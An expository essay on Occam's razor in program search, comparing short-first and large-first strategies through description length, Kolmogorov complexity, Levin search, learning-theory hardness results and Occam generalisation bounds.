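# Occam's razor in program search: looking for short programs directly, or building large ones and compressing them

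## Two ways to search for a program: short first or large first

Program search means looking through a space of possible programs for one that fits given data or meets a specification. "Program" here includes a few lines of code that print a number sequence, a formula that relates the height of a fall to its duration, and a trained neural network, which is a long list of numbers (its weights) plus fixed rules for combining them with an input. Usually a great many programs fit the data or meet the specification, and they differ enormously in size.

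Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. In program search, this means favouring short programs, but a search can apply that preference at different stages. Short-first search tries or rewards short programs from the beginning. Large-first search finds a working program of any length and then shortens it. Comparing the two approaches requires a measure of program length.

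### Length in bits

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a code fixed beforehand. If writers could choose the code afterwards, they could make any description short by using a one-letter name. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* illustrates this with an accusation of witchcraft. Abbreviating the accusation to "Fnord!" doesn't shorten the description, because someone must first tell the listener what the word means.

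A general-purpose programming language can serve as the code for describing data. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a single line of code with a loop prints it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence in quotation marks, which saves nothing. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s. No rule predicts its every bit, but the imbalance alone allows a saving of more than a quarter.

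The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the object and then halts. Switching to another general-purpose language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, because a program in one language can be run in the other by putting an interpreter in front of it. Grünwald warns that for short data this constant can still determine which hypothesis is preferred. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity for every object, and data that looks random may still have a short program. For example, Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step, and its centre column looks like a series of coin tosses. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) gives a 74.5-bit program for the first 500 terms of that column.

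Real data contain errors and accidents, and a program that reproduces all of them exactly may say little about the pattern underneath. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced, therefore splits the bill in two. It selects the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits for the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number of bits for the data once the reader has the hypothesis. A straight line through scattered points is cheap to state and leaves large errors to write down. A polynomial of very high degree passes through every point and costs as much to state as it saves in errors. The minimum of the sum tends to fall somewhere between them.

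### A string with ten errors

Suppose a string of 1,000 bits alternates between 0 and 1 (010101...), except at 10 irregular places where the bit is flipped. Its literal description is a print instruction followed by the string itself, a little over 1,000 bits in total.

The rival description starts with a loop that prints "01" 500 times. Written in the style of Grünwald's example, the loop has about 40 characters, or 320 bits at 8 bits per character. Its output differs from the target string in 10 places, so the description must also specify these exceptions. Stating how many there are, from 0 to 1,000, takes 10 bits. Listing their positions one by one would take about 10 bits each, or 100 in total, but a list also records an order, which isn't needed. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 positions out of 1,000, so a number identifying one of them takes log₂ of that figure, or about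 78 bits.

| | 1,000 bits, 10 errors | 10,000 bits, 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Loop, L(H) | 320 | 328 |
| Number of errors | 10 | 14 |
| Positions of errors | 78 | 803 |
| Two-part total | 408 | 1,145 |
| Literal printing | just over 1,000 | just over 10,000 |

The two-part code is shorter because literal printing must include all 1,000 bits, while the loop produces 990 of them from a program of fixed length. This count leaves out the rule that turns the 78-bit number back into positions, because the rule is treated as part of the code agreed beforehand. Including it would add a fixed length of some hundreds of bits, which might cancel most of the saving on the short string but would hardly reduce it on the long one.

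The saving depends on the errors being few. With 500 wrong bits at random places, listing their positions would take about 995 bits, and the loop would not shorten the description. If the wrong bits were instead at every hundredth place, a slightly longer loop could produce them, and no list of exceptions would be needed. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), where P(D|H) is the probability it gives the data. The hypothesis "alternation, with one bit in a hundred wrong at random" gives 81 bits for this string, close to the 88 bits of the explicit list.

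Storing the exceptions inside the program does not shorten the total description, since the same bits then count toward L(H). In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, six coin tosses come out HTTHHT. The hypothesis that the coin was fixed to give exactly that sequence fits 64 times better than the hypothesis of a fair coin, but its program must store six more bits. If each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, the penalty is also a factor of 64.

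The loop can also be used to predict bit 1,001, while the literal description cannot. If errors continue at the same rate, the prediction has a 99% chance of being right.

### Bits, running time and parameters

People call a program compact if it has few bits, runs quickly or has few parameters (adjustable numbers), but a program can have one of these properties without the others. A program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to its end would fit on a page, but no computer could finish running it. A table of all products of two 16-bit numbers takes up about 17 gigabytes and gives each answer in one look-up, while schoolbook multiplication needs only a few lines of code but takes more steps.

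AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned from the rules of the game and its own play, without human examples. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, while the trained network is large and plays at a superhuman level. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network contains almost nothing beyond that short description, because running the algorithm would regenerate it. Finzi and colleagues consider this plainly wrong for anyone with a limited computer, and propose a measure of the structure such an observer can extract. The physicist Stephen Hsu had made a similar point in *Eric Baum* (2009). The basic laws of physics fit on a sheet of paper, but Hsu observed that a compact theory of everything would probably be of little help in designing a jet airliner.

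One remedy is to penalize programs for running time as well as length. Levin's *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* uses a quantity called Kt, which is the smallest value, among suitable programs, of length plus the logarithm of running time. One extra bit of length then counts as much as doubling the running time.

Counting parameters is even cruder. In Grünwald's polynomial example, the description length of a hypothesis depends on both the number of coefficients and their precision. A network with a million weights all equal to 0.5 can be described in one line. A single parameter can encode a long book if it is written to a million digits. Piepenbrock (2020) describes an experiment based on this difference between parameter count and description length, in which the researchers searched for short programs that print the weights of a very simple network.

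### Solomonoff's ideal and Baum's thesis

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the purest form of the preference for short programs in 1964. His method predicts how a sequence continues by considering every program that generates the part seen so far. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every additional bit halves the weight. Treated as programs, the two descriptions of the 1,000-bit string differ by about 590 bits, so the loop with its exceptions would get roughly 10¹⁷⁸ times the weight of the literal printout. MDL selects one hypothesis, whereas Solomonoff's method combines the weighted predictions of all the programs, including the long ones.

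No computer can run the full method, but small versions can be computed. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) applies the weighting to a toy language of five instructions with a cap on program length. There are 5^L programs of L instructions, so long programs vastly outnumber short ones, but the total weight of all programs of a given length still tends to fall as length grows. The paper also computes a version that penalises running time.

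Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, applied the idea to minds. His main thesis in *What Is Thought?* (2004) is that meaning consists in capturing and exploiting the compact structure of the world. He describes the genome as a mind's source code and the brain as its executable, and he attributes understanding to the compactness of the code. The abstract of his lecture, NASA's *What is Thought?* (2004), gives the reasoning: a program that works well in so many situations can be compact only by reusing its parts, and parts that work in many places have to capture real features of the world.

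Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, illustrates this with the growth of a limb. Engineers might specify bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately, at great length, and any change to the bones would require matching changes to everything else. In the embryo, muscle cells attach to whatever bone is there, nerves grow towards the muscles, and vessels grow towards cells short of oxygen. The instructions are brief, and a mutation that alters the bone can still produce a working limb.

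Finding such a program takes many trials. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's very rough estimates. The program in human DNA has about 80 million bits, and perhaps 10³⁵ creatures lived and died while it evolved. If each creature had tested one program, in order of length, the search would have reached only programs of about 116 bits. Baum's 2008 paper uses a higher figure of 10⁴⁴ creatures, which raises the limit only to about 146 bits. Baum therefore supposed that evolution works more like a method whose number of trials grows as the fourth power of the program's length. For 80 million bits, that means about 4 × 10³¹ trials, which is fewer than either estimate of the number of creatures.

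Palermo notes that evolution has no fixed data set to reproduce and no agreed measure of the fittest organism, so the analogy with program search is loose. Baum himself attributes much of the difference between human and ape cognition to culture, which is not encoded in the genome. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *Yes we think, but not like a machine does* (2004), rejected the premise that the mind is like a computer program. The link between compactness and generalisation, meaning success on new cases from the same source, does not depend on that premise and can be tested on ordinary programs.

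### The case for starting large

In Baum's story, the search reached a compact result by moving from one working genome to the next, not by short-first enumeration. Supporters of large-first search propose to do something similar on purpose. Engineers train an overparameterised network, one with more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit the training data. They can then prune it, which means removing weights while trying to keep its performance, or distil it by training a small model to imitate its outputs. Similarly, a programmer gets sprawling code to work and later rewrites it more briefly.

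Long solutions far outnumber short ones, but that does not by itself make a blind search more likely to succeed among long programs. Suppose a 40-bit program does the job and the language ignores everything after the halt instruction. Then 2⁶⁰ programs of 100 bits also do the job, one for each way of filling the 60 idle bits. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ programs of that length, so a random draw hits one of these copies with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, the same as the probability of hitting the original among the 40-bit programs. Size helps only if the larger space also holds solutions that are not padded copies, or if the search can approach one step by step.

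The better argument for starting with a large program is that it can guide the search. Hill climbing, which improves a candidate in small steps, tests whether each change helps given the rest of the program, and a large program may offer more changes that help. Once a program works, the search can also check every shorter version against it.

How well the compression stage works depends on the problem. For the alternating string, a large-first search could start from the literal printout, which requires no search. It could then fold the repeated pairs into loops, merge the loops, and list the breaks as exceptions. Each edit is easy to find and leaves the output correct. The literal printout of Rule 30's 500 bits also requires no search, but it has no obvious repeats to fold. Shortening it substantially requires discovering the rule, which a short-first search also has to do.

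### Finding and trusting

Arguments about the two strategies often mix the question of how much computation each needs to find an acceptable program with the question of whether to trust that program. The amount of computation is separate from the length of the resulting program. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) includes this distinction in its model of human learners, with one limit on the description length of the program a learner retains and another on the processing used to propose candidates. Baum describes evolution as using almost unlimited computation to search for a program and retaining a very short one.

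Trust in a program depends on its finished form, including how well it generalises. Baum worries that loosely constrained systems can memorise their examples, as a program that prints them verbatim does. Short hypotheses come with statistical guarantees against this, although Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* that long programs can have the same kind of guarantee if there are few enough of them. Generalisation can also be tested directly. Silva accepts a program as the generator of a sequence only if it is shorter than the terms it was fitted to and predicts terms held back from the search. A program compressed from one ten times longer could be tested the same way.

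The other part of trust is whether a person can inspect a program and establish what it will do, including in situations that nobody has tried. A program can have this property without generalising well, or the reverse. Anyone can check a multiplication table entry by entry, but it is useless for numbers outside it. Rule 30 is short enough to read in a minute, but the reader still cannot see from it what the five-hundredth bit will be. Baum expects compact code to do well on new problems, yet wrote that the codings evolution found "may inherently be hard to understand".

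## What theorems say about finding the shortest program

No algorithm can find the shortest program for all data, however long it runs. The task becomes possible if the candidate programs' running time is limited, but the computation required grows steeply with program length. In some cases, a longer solution is provably easier to find.

### Why no algorithm finds it

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of every string x. Suppose one existed and was 9,000 bits long. A second program could use it to check all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string exists, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. The second program consists of the first, a loop, and the number one million, which takes 20 bits in binary, so its total length might be 10,000 bits. It would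 print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The argument also works for a longer starting program, because the threshold can be raised to any number n, and writing n takes only about log₂ n bits.

An algorithm that found the shortest program for any x would also give K(x), which is that program's length, so it can't exist either. One can approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has so far halted with output x. The recorded length eventually reaches K(x), but a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will halt. Large-first search has the same problem at its compression stage, because one can check that a program has become shorter, but there is no general test for whether it can be shortened further.

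The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that a proof can supply that test in only finitely many cases. The argument applies to any formal system that proves nothing false. A formal system here means fixed axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. For any number n, a search program can go through all the system's proofs until it finds one establishing that some program p, longer than n bits, is the shortest for its output. It then runs p and prints the result. The search program needs a fixed number of bits for the axioms and the proof checker, plus about log₂ n bits for n. If n is large enough and such a proof exists, the search program is shorter than p and has the same output, so p is not the shortest and the system has proved something false. The system therefore contains no such proof for any program above a certain length. Only finitely many programs are below that length,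 while there are infinitely many shortest programs.

A time limit removes both obstacles. Every program either prints the string within t steps or counts as a failure, so one can try them all. *Exact Search-To-Decision Reductions for Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* reports the conjecture that finding the shortest program under such a limit requires brute force. According to Levin, Kolmogorov suggested the search for short, fast programs as a good candidate for a problem that provably takes exponential time, but nobody has yet found a proof.

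### Levin search and its price

The computer scientist Leonid Levin published the standard method for this kind of search in 1973. It applies to problems where one can check a proposed answer quickly, such as finding a program that reproduces given data. One version works as follows:

1. Set a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Run every program of length l up to log₂ t, and give each one t × 2^(−l) steps.
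3. Check every output, and stop if one is correct.
4. Otherwise double t and start again.

No program in the language may be the beginning of another. The shares 2^(−l) then add up to at most 1, so a round takes at most t steps. A five-bit program stuck in an endless loop uses only t/32 steps per round and cannot block the other programs.

Suppose a program of l bits solves the problem in T steps, including the check. It finishes in the first round whose budget reaches 2^l × T steps. That budget is less than twice 2^l × T, and all the rounds together take less than twice as many steps as the last one, so the total is below 4 × 2^l × T. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the bound without the factor of 4 for an idealised version that runs all programs in parallel.

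By that bound, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would find a 20-bit program with a running time of 1,000 steps in about a second. A 40-bit program with the same running time could take 13 days, and a 60-bit one about 37,000 years. Finding a program as long as the 408-bit description of the alternating string with ten errors would take far too long to be practical.

Levin search is nonetheless optimal in one sense. It also runs whichever program solves a class of problems fastest, so it is slower than that program by a factor that does not depend on the particular problem. But the factor is 2^l, where l is the program's length in bits, and that length depends on the language. Levin points out that every bit a clumsy language wastes doubles the search time. He suspects that human brains have a frugal language built in, but calls this "just a feeling".

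Hutter's algorithm avoids this multiplication. It searches for proofs that a program is correct and runs within a stated time, and it always executes the fastest program certified so far. For any such program, it needs at most five times the proven time bound, plus a constant multiple of the time it takes to compute that bound, plus another constant. The exponential slowdown moves into these two constants, which Hutter calls "tremendous". One of them grows with 2 to the power of the proof's length.

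His algorithm is also short, consisting of a specification of the problem and a fixed search routine. Yet on large enough inputs it takes at most about five times as long as any provably correct program whose time bound is quick to compute, however long that program is. Longer programs of this kind can therefore save time on the inputs people actually have, but they cannot make running time grow more slowly as inputs get larger.

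The exponent l shrinks if the searcher already has useful material. If a library contains 40 of the 60 bits a program needs, only 20 remain to guess, and the search runs 2⁴⁰ times faster. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) proves a general version for problems with checkable answers. The logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from past data equals the algorithmic information the data share with the solution, roughly the number of bits the data save in describing the solution.

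This speed-up cannot exceed 2^K(q), where q is the process that generates both the data and the tasks. If that process is very simple, past data can help only a little. Achille and Soatto conclude that such a solver should keep as much information about its training data as it can, since a fact that was useless for one task may shorten the search on another. This is a reason to make the searcher large, though the program it finds may still be short. The theorem limits what an ideal solver could gain, and a trained network may gain much less.

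### A case where the longer formula is easier to find

The best-known theorem in favour of large-first search concerns logical rules. Suppose a club admits a person under this rule:

(member AND adult) OR (guest AND accompanied) OR (staff AND NOT suspended).

This is a three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form), which means three terms joined by OR. Each term joins literals with AND, and a literal is a yes-or-no variable or its negation. The learner sees people the club admitted and people it turned away, and has to find a rule that fits.

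Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, proved that no efficient algorithm can always learn such rules if it must return a three-term DNF. The result assumes that randomised algorithms cannot efficiently solve all NP problems, a large family of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. The proof translates a colouring puzzle into a learning problem. The puzzle is to give each point in a graph, a set of points with some joined by lines, one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This puzzle is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for the whole family.

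The translation uses one variable per point. Each point gives an accepted example in which its variable is 0 and all others are 1. Each line gives a rejected example in which the variables of its two end points are 0 and all others are 1. Given a valid colouring, the red term is the AND of the variables of all points that are not red, and the other two terms are built the same way. The accepted example for a red point satisfies the red term, because that term omits the only variable that is 0. The rejected example for a line satisfies no term, because its end points differ in colour and so every term includes the variable of at least one of them. Conversely, any three-term DNF that fits the examples yields a valid colouring, so a fast learner could be used to colour graphs fast. Pitt and Valiant used a more general puzzle that also covers rules of two terms, but ordinary colouring is enough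 for three.

The same rule has a longer form that is much easier to find. The club rejects a person exactly when every term contains at least one false literal. So the rule holds when, for every way of picking one literal from each term, at least one of the three is true. The six literals of the club's rule give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such picks:

(member OR guest OR staff) AND (member OR guest OR NOT suspended) AND six more clauses.

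A three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) can be rewritten as a 3-CNF (conjunctive normal form with at most three literals per clause). With 20 variables, the DNF has at most 60 literals, while the 3-CNF may have up to 8,000 clauses.

To learn a 3-CNF, the algorithm starts with every possible clause and deletes those that an accepted example violates. If the club admits an adult member who is neither a guest nor on the staff and comes alone, the algorithm deletes the clause (guest OR staff OR accompanied). It never deletes a clause of the true rule, so the remaining formula accepts nobody whom the true rule rejects. With 20 variables there are 9,920 possible clauses, and a computer can easily test each one against every example.

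The price is in data. A standard bound states that

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough for any formula that fits them all to have an error of at most ε on new cases, with probability 1 − δ. Here |H| is the number of formulas in the hypothesis class, the set from which the learner may choose. It enters because every additional formula is another that might fit by luck. For 10% error and 99% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01.

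With 20 variables, each can appear in a term as itself, negated, or not at all, so there are 3²⁰ terms and at most 3⁶⁰ three-term formulas. For the 3-CNF, a clause has three places, and a crude count with any of 40 literals in each place gives 40³ = 64,000 clauses. Each clause may be in or out of the formula.

| | Three-term DNF | 3-CNF |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas, crude count | 3⁶⁰ | 2^64,000 |
| Bits to single one out | 95 | 64,000 |
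| Examples that suffice | about 700 | about 440,000 |
| Finding a formula that fits | NP-hard | polynomial time |

Counting each clause only once reduces the larger figure to about 69,000 examples, which is still nearly a hundred times the figure for the short class. The gap widens with size, because doubling the number of variables roughly doubles the figure for the short class and multiplies the figure for the large one by eight. These numbers of examples are sufficient, but a learner might manage with fewer. A good solver might also handle a problem with only twenty variables even in the short form, since NP-hardness concerns how running time grows with problem size. Pitt and Valiant add that their proof establishes infeasibility only for particular distributions of examples, so natural data may be easier.

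In this example, the second stage of large-first search is as hard as the original problem. If a compressor could turn the learned 3-CNF into a three-term DNF that gives the same answers on the examples, whenever one exists, then learning the 3-CNF, which is easy, and compressing it would solve the colouring puzzle. Large-first search therefore avoids the difficulty only when a working rule is enough and the formula can stay long.

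Extra length alone doesn't make the search easy. Pitt and Valiant show that learning rules with k terms, where k is at least 4, remains NP-hard even if the learner may use up to 2k − 3 terms. A ten-term rule, for example, is still hard to learn when the learner may use 17. The 3-CNF helps because the learner can test each clause separately against the accepted examples, whereas with a DNF it must work out which term should cover which examples.

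Some problems are hard to learn however the answer is written. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, distinguishes this hardness from the kind that depends on one way of writing the answer. Proving the more general kind requires stronger assumptions, like those cryptography relies on. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved it for general logical formulas and for finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of states. Learning such classes remains hard in the worst case even if the learner may return a larger program.

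### Small networks and oversized ones

Similarly, even a tiny neural network can be hard to train perfectly. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) studied a network with n yes-or-no inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold. Geometrically, the hidden nodes are two planes that cut the space of inputs into four regions, and the output node decides which regions count as "yes". Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means the problem is NP-hard and a proposed solution is easy to check.

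They also considered a variant in which the output is "yes" when exactly one of the hidden nodes fires. Training it is also NP-complete if inputs may take three values. Yet a single threshold node can classify any data that this network can, provided its inputs include all products of pairs of the original ones. This works because the network's output depends on whether a point lies on the same side of both hidden nodes' planes, and so on the sign of the product of two linear expressions. That product expands into a weighted sum of the original inputs and their pairwise products. Linear programming can find the single node's weights in polynomial time. If there were originally 20 yes-or-no inputs, the single node has 210.

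Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, considered the extreme case of a network with at least as many hidden neurons as training examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples. If the weights into the hidden layer are set at random and kept fixed, each example produces its own pattern of hidden activity, and in general these patterns are linearly independent. Fitting the examples then means solving 1,000 linear equations with at least 1,000 adjustable output weights, so an exact fit exists and is easy to compute. The same procedure would fit random labels equally well. Livni and colleagues therefore say that networks of this size will overfit in any reasonable scenario, fitting the training examples but failing on new ones.

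They also show that learning, unlike fitting, stays hard even when the learner can choose any network. Suppose a two-layer network of threshold neurons generates the data, and its number of hidden neurons grows with the number of inputs, however slowly. Under an assumption about average-case complexity, no efficient algorithm can always learn to predict such data, whatever kind of predictor it returns. So a large enough network makes it easy to fit the examples, but in the worst case it still predicts new ones badly.

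Livni and colleagues prove that a tradeoff between these extremes is possible for two-layer networks whose neurons square their input. Their algorithm adds one neuron at a time and finds each by a standard matrix computation. To come within ε of the lowest training loss that k neurons can reach, it needs somewhat more than 2βk²/ε neurons, where β is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss function. If β is 1, the algorithm may need about 2,000 neurons to come within 0.1 of the lowest loss that ten neurons can reach.

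One experiment used ordinary gradient training to fit networks of 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden neurons to data generated by a random network of 60. The larger networks converged much faster. This agrees with the theorems, but they don't explain it, because the exact-fit argument would require far more than 480 neurons for a large sample.

### Drawing large programs blindly

Each of these successes depends on a method that exploits the form of the larger solution. A search that draws large programs at random does not exploit that form, and the padded copies of an l-bit program make up only a 2^(−l) fraction of any longer program space.

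Blind sampling therefore has a simplicity bias, even though it does not reward short programs. The padded copies of a 20-bit program are about a billion times as common as those of a 50-bit program. Long programs that are not padded copies hardly change this bias. By Levin's coding theorem, the share of all programs that print a given finite output is at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the output's Kolmogorov complexity. Experiments are needed to determine whether random settings of a neural network's weights show a similar bias.

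The bias does not make the search faster. Finding a 20-bit program by blind sampling takes about a million draws on average, while trying all programs of up to 20 bits in order takes at most about two million trials. If many different outputs meet the specification, their probabilities add up and sampling succeeds sooner.

A guide that makes the solution more probable speeds up a search. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) analyses searches guided by a policy, which assigns probabilities to sequences of actions. It gives a bound on search time that depends on the probability of the sequences that reach the goal. Writing a program one instruction at a time is a search of this kind. If a trained network raises the probability of a 40-bit program from 2^(−40) to 2^(−10), the expected number of draws needed to find it falls from about a trillion to about a thousand.

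### Most long programs have no short equivalent

Large-first search also needs its large solution to be compressible, and counting shows that this is rare. A lookup table for 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 one-bit entries, and every different table computes a different function. Because there are far fewer short programs than tables, fewer than one table in a thousand has an equivalent program more than ten bits shorter. A three-term DNF can express at most 3⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10²⁸) of the 2^1,048,576 possible functions.

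Many long programs are just short programs padded with bits that have no effect. But among programs that use all their bits to do something distinct, almost none has a substantially shorter equivalent. A search that fills its table with arbitrary answers for inputs the data don't cover will almost certainly end up with a program that can't be shortened much.

The counting argument applies only to exact equivalents, though. If a compressor can change the answers on cases that the specification leaves open, it may find a short program even when the large one has no short equivalent. Pruning and distillation have this freedom, since they are meant to preserve a network's performance rather than every output. Their success depends on whether a short program meets the specification and whether the large one helps to find it.

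### Why a powerful general predictor cannot be short

Some tasks have no short program, and *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), by Shane Legg, proves this for general prediction. A predictor here reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one, and it learns the sequence if its guesses are always right from some point on. Solomonoff's ideal method learns every computable sequence but is not itself computable, so Legg asked how short a computable substitute could be.

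For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it at every step and outputs the opposite of its guess, so that the predictor gets every bit wrong. This program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore have at least about n bits itself, or the sequence it always gets wrong would be among those it is supposed to learn. Legg also shows that a predictor of little more than n bits is enough.

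Sequences that only a long predictor can learn are extremely slow to compute. Legg gives one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit eventually takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the sequence so far. With unlimited computation, this predictor would be good enough for any sequence that anyone could generate in practice, but after 100 bits a single prediction takes up to about 10⁶⁰ steps.

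Legg notes that his argument also works for measures of complexity that include running time, because reversing a guess adds almost no complexity. A powerful predictor must score high on a measure that combines program length and running time, but it may be slow instead of long. The theorem does not establish how large a fast predictor for real data has to be.

Legg's paper ends with an argument that uses Chaitin's method of proof. A program could search through all proofs for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. For large n, this search program would be much shorter than any such predictor, yet it would produce one. So no consistent formal system can contain such proofs beyond a certain n, which Legg estimates to be on the order of 1,000 bits. He concludes that, past some point, the development of very general predictors has to be mainly experimental.

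## What theorems say about trusting a short hypothesis

A program that fits all the data may still be wrong about most new cases. But if the program is short and there are many examples, a theorem limits how often it can be wrong about new cases from the same source. Some textbooks present this theorem as a justification of Occam's razor. The proof uses only the fact that there are few short programs, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much that has to do with simplicity.

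### The Occam bound

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer in more than 5% of cases. The chance that it gets 200 independent examples right is less than 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. Getting them all right would therefore be strong evidence in favour of a program chosen before the examples were seen. But a search chooses a program because it fits the examples, and among a million programs this bad, up to 35 on average would fit them all by luck.

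In general, a program with an error rate above ε fits m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To cover all programs at once, one fixes a code before seeing the data. With a code like that of Levin search, the values 2^(−b) for programs of b bits add up to at most 1. Each program of b bits then gets an allowance of δ × 2^(−b), which is the probability with which it may pass the test despite being bad. The chance that at least one bad program passes is no greater than the sum of these allowances, and the sum is at most δ. This step is known as the union bound. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ × 2^(−b) and solving for ε gives

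ε = (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every program of b bits that fits all m examples has an error rate no larger than this. The bound on three-term formulas and 3-CNFs in the previous section is the same result for a class whose members all have names of the same length.

| Length of program | Error at most, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01 | Examples needed for an error of 1% |
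|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.7% | about 7,400 |
| 1,000 bits | 7% | about 70,000 |
| 10,000 bits | 69% | about 694,000 |

The 69% error bound in the last row is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A program of 10,000 bits can store a yes-or-no answer for each of the 10,000 examples, so its success on them doesn't show that it will be right on new ones. The confidence level affects the bounds much less than program length does. Raising confidence from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to each bound.

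If someone picks a single program before the examples arrive, identifying it takes no bits, so b is zero. If that program then gets 10,000 fresh examples right, its error is at most 0.05%, with 99% confidence, whatever its length. This is the ordinary test on held-out data. The bits count against a program only when the same examples are used both to choose it and to judge it.

Real data contain errors, so even a good program may get some of the examples wrong. A similar argument then limits how far its true error can exceed its error on the examples. The limit is the square root of (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m). For 1,000 bits and 10,000 examples, this is 19 percentage points, compared with 7% for a program that gets every example right.

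Four computer scientists, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, published a result of this kind in 1987. They claimed that Occam's razor, in words quoted by Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, "produces hypotheses that with high probability will be predictive of future observations". They knew that finding the shortest fitting hypothesis can be NP-hard, so they asked for less. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, restate their definition. An Occam algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a hypothesis that fits all m examples and has at most

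ℓ^c × m^α

bits. Here ℓ is the length of the true rule, c is at least 1, and α is at least 0 but less than 1. Because α is less than 1, the permitted length grows more slowly than the number of examples, and the error bound shrinks towards zero.

For example, if c = 1, α = 1/2 and the true rule has 100 bits, then given a million examples the algorithm may return a program of 100,000 bits, and the bound is 6.9%. Given 100 million examples, it may return a program of a million bits, and the bound falls to 0.7%, although the program is 10,000 times as long as the rule. The guarantee therefore requires a program much shorter than the list of answers it reproduces, but not one close to the shortest possible.

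### Long rules with the same guarantee

This derivation does not depend on what the programs are like. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, pointed this out nine years before the paper by Blumer and his colleagues. Pearl showed that hypotheses from a language with a low limit on complexity deserve more credence when they fit the data. He then added, in a passage Sterkenburg quotes, that any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. He concluded that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

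In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi uses a deliberately absurd example to show that the error bound depends on the number of candidate rules, not their length. He lists all possible rules in some order and keeps only those whose serial number is p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, 1,229 rules remain. For p = 7 the serial number already has about 696,000 digits, so most of these rules are enormously long when written out. If one of them fits all 10,000 examples, the union bound limits its error to 0.12% with 99% confidence. For a 100-bit program that fits them all, the limit is a looser 0.7%, because it is one of far more candidates.

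In this theorem, a "short" hypothesis is one with a short name in a list that predates the data. Once the list exists, 11 bits can pick out any member. Unlike Yudkowsky's "Fnord!", these names really are short, because the listener already has the list. Shalizi notes that a random set of equally few rules would do just as well, and such a set has no short recipe. This answers the objection that "the rule with serial number 7^(7^7)" is itself a short description.

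Shalizi also objects that the razor is about truth, whereas the theorem is about prediction. A model known to be false can predict better than the true one if the true one has too many unknowns to estimate. He argues that a defence of the razor would have to explain why choosing the simplest theory leads to the truth better than choosing the one whose statement uses the letter "e" least often.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann formalized the point about numbers in 2020. For inputs of a given length, an Occam algorithm effectively considers some number C of the simplest hypotheses. Herrmann defined an "anti-Occam" algorithm that considers the C most complex ones and showed that it needs the same number of examples. The anti-Occam algorithm works only if one of its C hypotheses fits the data. Herrmann argued that Occam algorithms face the same problem, since nobody knows beforehand whether the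 true rule is simple. In his view, both kinds of algorithm must assume that the hypotheses are similar enough that any such set contains one that fits.

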